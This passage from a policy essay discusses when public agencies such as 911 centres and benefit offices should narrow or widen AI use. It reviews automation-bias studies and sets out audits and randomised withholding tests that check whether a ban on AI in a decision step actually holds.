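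Frequent model updates are a harder problem, because a service that needs 600 days of cases to test a strict limit will never finish if the vendor replaces the model every three months. The agency could keep using the old version while it tests a new one silently, and skip the versions in between. Vendors will object that this leaves callers with outdated software. That objection has some merit for transcription, where an update is easy to test and a newer model is probably better. It has less merit for referrals away from an ambulance, because a newer model whose referrals nobody has followed up may be better on average and still miss a kind of patient whom the old one caught.

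### Events that narrow the scope at once

Some events should close a step immediately, before anyone has worked out the cause:

- Someone dies or suffers serious harm after a decision that the AI's output reached, and a link is plausible.
- The log shows that a barred output reached a decider.
- The vendor changes the model without notice, or outside the plan.
- The number of misses exceeds what the board allowed.
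- The log or the follow-up of callers stops working, so nobody could detect a miss.
- The work itself changes, for example through a new disease, a new dispatch protocol or a new rule on eligibility.

Lapsed follow-up is a reason to close a step to AI, because permission to use AI there depended on the agency's ability to find mistakes. This reason is easy to overlook, since nothing has visibly gone wrong. Changes to the work are another reason, especially in benefits. A tool tested on last year's Medicaid renewals has no track record on the new work requirements.

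Any supervisor on duty should be able to narrow the AI's scope without having to prove her case. The responsible officer then has a few working days to confirm or reverse the decision and write down why. If the officer finds a fault in the software, the AI stays excluded from that step until the vendor has fixed the fault and the new version has passed its tests.

Nervous staff may switch off useful tools. Even a good tool will sometimes miss an emergency, and closing the step after every miss could make the service erratic. Closing only the affected step limits the damage. If a translation error leads to a wrong referral, the supervisor can stop referrals that rely on translation and leave the cardiac arrest alerts running, since switching those off could also lead to a death. A needless pause in referrals means some extra ambulance trips, which the agency already accepts wherever that step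 is closed.

### What it takes to widen the scope

Widening the use of AI should be slower and need more agreement than narrowing it. The evidence must come from the step and the people the agency wants to add. A tool that handles minor complaints well may still fail on chest pain, and one that approves benefits accurately may still refuse them wrongly. Before adding a high-risk step, the agency needs the same replay, silent run, follow-up and paired cases required to open any closed step.

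Two common arguments should not count as evidence. The first, that nobody has complained, means little when callers and claimants don't know that AI took part. The second is that the tool may as well decide because staff already follow it most of the time. Staff may follow it because it is right or because they have stopped checking, and influence tests are needed to tell which.

The board should vote in public on a written proposal that includes the new scope, the evidence, the opposing arguments and an expiry date. The agency then amends the vendor's contract, because obligations written for the old scope don't cover the new one. The agency first uses AI for the newly opened step at one site or on one shift, and AI is excluded from that step again on the expiry date unless the board renews its approval.

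### Public notice

An agency should publish the exclusion, each product's permission list, and a dated history of changes to both. It should give notice and time for comments before it expands what AI may do, and give notice within days after any reduction. People who first hear of a tool from a headline can be misinformed, as happened in New Orleans in August 2026. The Shreveport Times wrongly reported that AI would answer 911 calls instead of humans, national outlets repeated the claim, and worried residents called the city council and the mayor's office. OPCD published its detailed explanation only afterwards.

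Canada's immigration department (IRCC) discloses more about its tools than most agencies do. It publishes a list of them, describes what each one does and links to the impact assessments. It keeps the tools' rules secret to prevent fraud, but according to IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*, staff routinely compare the tools' results with applications that get a full human review. Some secrecy about rules is reasonable, but an exclusion doesn't need to be secret, because a fraudster gains nothing from knowing that software may not refuse a claim.

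People still cannot learn from a public list what happened in their own cases. New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* reports that applicants who face refusals or long delays often cannot tell whether automated sorting affected them. A benefit office can fix this by naming in every decision letter any AI tool whose output reached the official. Emergency calls allow less time, but a voice system can identify itself in three or four words. Government Technology reports that New Orleans does not explicitly tell callers they are speaking to AI, although the voice is obviously not human. Callers who know they are speaking to a machine may be quicker to say "no" and wait for a person.

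## Testing whether an exclusion holds

A call centre can ban AI from referrals, build the ban into its software and still find that call-takers refer more people when the AI is running. Any output the centre still permits could be the cause. The centre has to test for this effect, because reading the policy won't reveal it.

### How AI gets into a closed decision

A benefit office might bar AI from refusing claims but let officials use AI summaries to find information in a file. If a summary leaves out a symptom, an official may not look for it, even if she opens the original report as the rules require. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026), a study with a large Canadian child welfare agency, found that language models could trace themes through a case but could not correctly identify which notes concerned the family's goals, especially in complex cases.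 Newer models may do better, though the paper attributes the failure to the discretion these judgements require.

A flag kept off the decider's screen may still reach them through colleagues. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a Colorado county where teams of about five social workers choose which reported families to investigate. One member, usually the supervisor, looked up an algorithm's risk score and read it to the rest. A dispatcher could similarly learn of a flag from a supervisor's display or a colleague's remark.

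If officials know that the software puts doubtful claims last, a claim's position in the queue hints at what to decide, even if the software sends no message.

Time pressure makes this worse. In *Factors affecting emergency medical dispatchers decision making in stroke calls*, Norwegian dispatchers described cutting calls short because of their workload and a rule that they answer 90% of calls within ten seconds. An earlier study in Oslo found that when dispatchers missed a stroke, the median assessment lasted 55 seconds. A call-taker with less than a minute will probably use whatever is on the screen, though neither finding involves AI. In an extreme case from 2018, recounted by The Parliament Magazine, a self-driving car alerted its operator 0.2 seconds before it killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg.

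Targets can also reward agreement with the AI. A manager might ask staff to explain in writing whenever they disagree with it, but never when they agree. Software that reviews calls only after they end can still have this effect. If it marks down call-takers for sending ambulances to people it would have referred, they will learn to refer more people.

### What happens when the AI is wrong

Research on automation bias began in aviation and later moved to medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers.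 Other studies have found smaller effects. *Local Deployment of Open-Weight Language Models in Dermatology* cites a multicentre study of written cases in which biased AI predictions cut clinicians' accuracy by 11.3%.

The most relevant experiment for benefits is newer. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, gave 125 caseworkers at Los Angeles nonprofits a test of 45 difficult questions about food aid. A control group of 31 answered alone. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question, and the researchers had decided in advance which suggestions would be wrong. On the 35 questions that appeared with a wrong suggestion for at least some people, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by 18 percentage points from a base of 38%. Easy questions suffered most:

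| Difficulty | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| Medium | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| Hard | 22% | 68% | 13% |

Most caseworkers who would have known the answer to an easy question therefore got it wrong after seeing bad advice, though the size of that drop is uncertain because only four of the 35 questions were easy. Caseworkers also had almost no idea how accurate their chatbot was. The correlation between its actual accuracy and their estimate was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. The chatbot still helped on average, because most of its suggestions were right, but Gosciak and colleagues suggest that caseworkers should perhaps not use one at all for consequential questions such as eligibility.

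Professionals don't seem to notice bias in the advice either. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany, who made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from a fair AI or a discriminatory one. Participants followed the advice in 55% of cases, whichever AI they had. According to the EU Policy Lab (2025), the fair AI reduced gender bias in their decisions but did not eliminate it. The choice of AI therefore affected who got the job or the loan, even though a person made every decision.

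*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) provides some contrary evidence, counting nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine had online workers do tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts did something close to their real work, the bias was much weaker or absent. This objection partly applies to the food aid experiment, since no client was waiting and 37% of the caseworkers failed an attention check. It applies less to Swedish dispatchers, who were sending real ambulances and still chose the tool's top patient four times out of five.

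Few of these experiments resemble a live call. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* comes closer, because physicians received suggestions while still questioning the patient. It too reports a sign of over-reliance.

### Whether human oversight legitimises bad tools

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policies from around the world that require or recommend a human check on government algorithms. One flaw, he argues, is that people mostly can't do the checking, because they follow bad advice, reject good advice and sometimes add their own biases. For example, police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. Explanations of how an algorithm works have often failed to help, and some have made people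 trust wrong outputs more.

The second flaw is that, if the human check doesn't work, requiring it reassures the public about a tool that is no safer. The requirement also moves the blame from the leaders who bought the tool to the front-line worker who clicked "accept". Green would make an agency justify the tool in writing, with evidence that any human check works, and then win public approval before using it. He doesn't conclude that algorithms should decide alone.

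Grimon and Mills offer the best evidence against his pessimism. Their trial of 4,681 children randomized whether the team could see the risk score. Children whose teams could see it went on to have 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. That result was not quite statistically significant at the 5% level (p = 0.068), but the effect on a broader index of harm was (p = 0.046). Grimon and Mills estimate that teams with the score did better than the score alone would have, but they could not test this directly because the law did not allow a trial without human deciders.

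The teams had advantages that many overseers lack, because they heard the current allegation, which the algorithm did not use, and discussed each family together. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) takes a middle position, that oversight works if the overseer has the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control and suitable intentions. A lone call-taker who must answer the next call within seconds may have the power to overrule a suggestion but too little time to find out whether she should.

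Green seems right that an agency shouldn't assume its human check works, though the Colorado trial shows that some checks may work. His criticism also applies to exclusions, because an untested ban could reassure the public while the AI still influences the decision. An agency therefore needs tests that could show that its ban isn't working. Four tests are worth running, starting with the cheapest.

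### Checking access rights and logs

An auditor first logs in to a copy of the live system with the tool's account. She tries to enter a referral, change a priority and close a call, and each attempt should fail. She then repeats the attempts with the vendor's support account, which often has wider permissions.

Next, the reviewer picks perhaps 50 recent referrals and traces every AI output about each call, including who could see it and when. The vendor's count of outputs should match the agency's log. If the vendor produced 61 outputs and the agency logged 58, the agency has no record of where the other three went.

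Staff notes are also worth searching. Grimon and Mills found the score in the teams' notes for at least 73% of the decisions where workers could see it. A barred score in a case note is direct evidence of a breach. Notes that don't mention the score are much weaker evidence of compliance, since few people would record that they had glanced at a supervisor's screen.

Access rules can also fail when a case changes. In the Colorado trial, the score became available for 80 children who should not have had one, because their families' make-up had changed. An auditor should check claims that officials merged, transferred or reopened. She should also sit with staff for a few shifts, because no log records their use of chatbots on their own phones.

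### Feeding in cases the AI should not handle

A tester then enters invented cases from outside the tool's permitted scope and follows each one to its end:

| Test case | Default route |
|---|---|
| A child's call reaches a tool limited to adults | The model does not run, and the call-taker follows the protocol |
| A caller stays silent | The call goes to a person and keeps its place in the queue |
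| A referred caller rings back with new symptoms | A person reassesses her |
| A claimant's vulnerability marker has lapsed | An official handles the case |
| The software cannot read a payslip | Payment continues, and an official opens the document |
| The model crashes halfway through a claim | Payment continues, and an official takes over |

The tester has to check where each case ends up, because a tool can correctly reject a call and still leave it in a queue that nobody watches. She should also enter some ordinary cases that the tool is meant to accept, since a tool that rejected everything would otherwise pass.

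If ordinary code checks the scope, it will treat the same case the same way every time, so one run for each rule and software version may be enough. Cases that combine exclusions, such as a child who speaks only Spanish, should be tested separately. If a language model does any of the sorting, the tester needs to run many variations of each case. By the rule of three, 300 runs without a failure would put the failure rate for cases like these below about 1%, with 95% confidence. At least one round of testing should take place at the busiest hour, when the staff who make up the default route are least available.

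### Changing the output while the case stays the same

Neither of these tests measures how people use the outputs they are allowed to see. The agency can measure this by copying the food aid experiment and giving several officials the same case with different AI output.

For the forty-page disability file described earlier, one version of the AI summary could mention that the claimant can walk only on some days, and another could leave it out. Every official also has the full file, and the rules require her to read the original documents before refusing. If officials do this, the version of the summary they see should make little difference to how often they refuse. Suppose they refuse 20% of 200 claims with the complete summary and 35% of 200 with the incomplete one. That difference of 15 points, with a 95% interval of about 6 to 24, would mean that many officials are relying on the summary.

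Each official should see a given file only once, or she will notice the change. Decisions by the same official tend to resemble each other, so the true interval is somewhat wider than this calculation gives. A call centre can run the same test with actors playing callers, changing which words the software highlights or where the call appears in the list.

People may behave unusually well when they know they are being studied. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026), unemployment officials in Colorado drafted questions for claimants and employers on past claims. Reviewers preferred the drafts written without AI during the trial 56% of the time, and the questions the agency had originally sent 26% of the time. The officials may have been unusually skilled or had more time, but they may also have taken extra care because of the trial. Passing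 a test under observation is therefore weak evidence that an exclusion will hold when officials are busy and unobserved. Failing is stronger evidence that it won't, because officials who rely on a summary while being observed are unlikely to rely on it less when they aren't.

### Withholding the output at random

The most informative test takes place during real work. Suppose a centre has barred AI from referrals to a nurse line but lets software transcribe calls and highlight keywords. To test the exclusion, it hides the transcript and highlights for a randomly chosen half of its calls. Cardiac arrest alerts stay on for every call, since hiding them could lead to a death and would not help show whether the exclusion holds.

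After 2,000 calls in each group, call-takers have referred 200 callers (10.0%) without the AI's output and 264 (13.2%) with it. The difference is 3.2 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary by chance, is:

√(0.100 × 0.900 / 2,000 + 0.132 × 0.868 / 2,000) ≈ 0.0101, or about 1 point

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 1.2 to 5.2 points. Chance is an unlikely explanation, so the AI is influencing referrals and the exclusion has failed. The test doesn't show that the 64 extra referrals were mistakes, and the transcript may have helped call-takers recognise minor complaints. But the centre excluded AI from this step because nobody knew whether AI-influenced referrals were safe, and nobody knows yet.

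#### Keeping the two groups apart

The software should assign each call to a group when it arrives, before anyone sees it. Spangler and colleagues expected Swedish dispatchers to repeat the random draw when it hid the tool's advice, and some seem to have done so. They wrote code to keep repeated comparisons of patients in the same group, but it did not detect repeats where a dispatcher had added another patient.

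A caller who rings back should stay in the group they were first assigned to. Grimon and Mills randomised whole households so that a family reported again would not switch groups.

Queue order needs a different design, because moving one caller up moves others down, including callers in the comparison group. The centre can instead switch the ranking on and off for whole shifts and compare shifts rather than individual calls, which takes longer.

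Staff who have used the tool for years may also have learned to decide as it does, in which case hiding its output would change little. Spangler and colleagues looked for this kind of learning by checking whether dispatchers' decisions made without the tool improved over time, and found no sign of it. A centre can reduce the problem by running the test soon after it introduces the tool.

#### Why "no significant difference" is not a pass

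With only 200 calls in each group, referral rates of 10% and 13% would give a confidence interval for the difference of about −3 to 9 percentage points. The interval includes zero, so the difference is not statistically significant. It would still be careless to report that the AI had no effect, because the data are also compatible with the AI sending nine more callers in every hundred to a nurse. If an agency could pass by finding no significant difference, the easiest way to pass would be to test very few calls.

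It is easy to mistake a non-significant difference for evidence of no difference. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers compared doctors' notes on patients who had or hadn't used a chatbot before the appointment. They found no significant differences in five areas (p = 0.10 to 0.90) and concluded that the chatbot had caused no detectable, systematic changes in doctors' decisions. The word "detectable" is fair, but those p-values don't show how large a change the trial could have missed. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* is more careful, warning that a result with p = 0.10 in its sample of 42 physicians is not evidence that senior and less senior doctors benefited equally.

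To pass, the agency has to show that any effect is small. Before the test, the board sets a margin, such as one percentage point either way, and the whole 95% interval has to lie within it:

| Calls in each group | Referred without AI | Referred with AI | 95% interval for the difference (points) | Result with a one-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10.0% | 13.0% | −3.2 to 9.2 | Unclear |
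| 2,000 | 10.0% | 13.2% | 1.2 to 5.2 | Fail |
| 6,920 | 10.0% | 10.0% | −1.0 to 1.0 | Bare pass |
| 40,000 | 10.0% | 10.5% | 0.1 to 0.9 | Pass, with a small effect |

If both groups refer a share p of callers and the margin is m, the smallest number of calls that can pass is:

n = 2 × p × (1 − p) × (1.96 / m)²

With p at 10% and m at one percentage point, n is about 6,900 calls in each group, but the AI then passes only if the two observed rates are exactly equal, which would rarely happen even if it had no influence. For an AI with no influence to have an 80% chance of passing, the centre needs about 18,900 calls in each group, which would take just over a year at 100 calls a day.

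A margin of two points needs only a quarter as many calls as a margin of one point but permits twice the influence. At 100 calls a day, one point means one caller a day whose referral depends on the AI, or 365 a year. The board should consider that number when it chooses the margin. A small service that can't collect enough calls could pool its results with others that use the same software and rules. Otherwise, it should say openly that it hasn't shown that its exclusion holds.

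#### When the averages match

An AI can influence referrals without changing the overall referral rate. Suppose its output raises referrals from 10% to 14% among older callers and lowers them from 10% to 6% among an equal number of younger callers. The overall rate stays at 10%, so the centre passes even though the AI changes who gets an ambulance.

Something similar happened in the Colorado trial. Teams investigated about as many children when they saw the score as when they didn't, and seeing it did not make them more likely to investigate children with high scores. Comparing scores with decisions would therefore also have missed the effect, which appeared only in later hospital records. Among children whom teams chose not to investigate, those whose team had seen the score suffered less harm, so the teams had evidently chosen different families to investigate.

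Magesh and colleagues likewise found no clear effect of AI help on the time officials took or on the average quality of 788 drafts. But officials asked an average of 4.3 questions with the AI and 3.8 without it, so claimants and employers had more to answer. The trial had only eight officials, and reviewers strongly preferred the drafts that two of them wrote with AI.

An agency should compare the two groups by type of caller and by call-taker as well as overall. It should also follow up the callers it referred in each group and count how many needed an ambulance. It has to choose these comparisons in advance, because a long enough list will contain a "significant" difference by chance.

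### Signs of failure in routine data

Between tests, the agency can look for warning signs in records it already keeps. The best known is a rate of agreement between people and the algorithm close to 100%. Green notes that some official European guidance treats a decision as fully automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. He rightly objects that making people disagree more wouldn't fix a poor algorithm, but the rate is still useful as a warning.

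Agreement between the AI and call-takers needs a baseline, because they can agree often by chance. If each referred a random 10% of callers elsewhere and sent the rest an ambulance, they would agree on 82% of calls. A better measure is how often staff refer the callers whom the AI's hidden output would refer. If that rate was 40% during the silent run and is now 75%, the output has probably leaked to staff.

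Sudden shifts are easy to spot in a large service. A centre that takes 3,000 calls a month and refers 10% of them will refer about 300 people, and chance will rarely push the monthly figure below 250 or above 350. A rise like the 32% in Seattle would take it to nearly 400. A new protocol or a flu season could also cause such a jump, so it does not prove that the exclusion has failed, but it is a reason to run the withholding test early.

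Gaps between groups can appear while the total stays steady, for instance if referrals rise only among people who speak through an interpreter. A narrowing gap can also be a sign that an excluded tool is influencing decisions. In Colorado, teams without the score investigated low-scoring Black children far more often than other low-scoring children, and with the score they investigated both at similar rates, although some of the groups compared had as few as 23 children. That change may well be an improvement, but in an agency that had barred the score, it would still be evidence of a breach.

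### Who should run the tests

Neither the vendor nor the manager who chose the product should run the tests, because both would rather see a pass. An internal auditor who reports to the board can check access and logs every few months and submit out-of-scope cases after every software update. The other two tests need trained actors and a statistician, so a small agency might share them with neighbouring agencies or ask a university for help. The board should approve the margin, the number of cases and the main comparisons before anyone sees a result.

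Testers need to see the barred AI outputs to check whether staff decisions follow them, so nobody who decides cases should be a tester. Staff should know that tests take place, but not which cases are invented. The results should not count against individual call-takers, because that would give them a reason to hide how they use the tool, and because the fault usually lies in what the agency put on their screens.

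### When a test fails

The agency first switches off the output that is influencing the decision, or every output near the decision if it doesn't yet know which one is. In the worked example, the centre would switch off both the transcript and the highlights. It could then restore them one at a time, running a separate withholding test for each, to find the cause.

The centre also has to help the people already affected. The withholding test shows that the AI caused about 64 of the 264 referrals, but it can't identify which ones, so the centre should contact all 264 callers. It should also check on people it referred before the test began, when the same AI output was on screen. A benefit office would have officials decide the affected cases again without the AI and restore payments in the meantime.

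After a repair, the agency repeats the test on new cases with the same margin, even though it will be tempted to widen the margin or relabel the AI's influence as a permitted exception. If that influence looks beneficial, as it did in Colorado, the board can consider allowing AI in that step, but only with the evidence it usually requires.

If the result is unclear, the agency should test more cases. Until then, it should not tell the public that the AI has no influence on the decision, because it doesn't know whether that is true.
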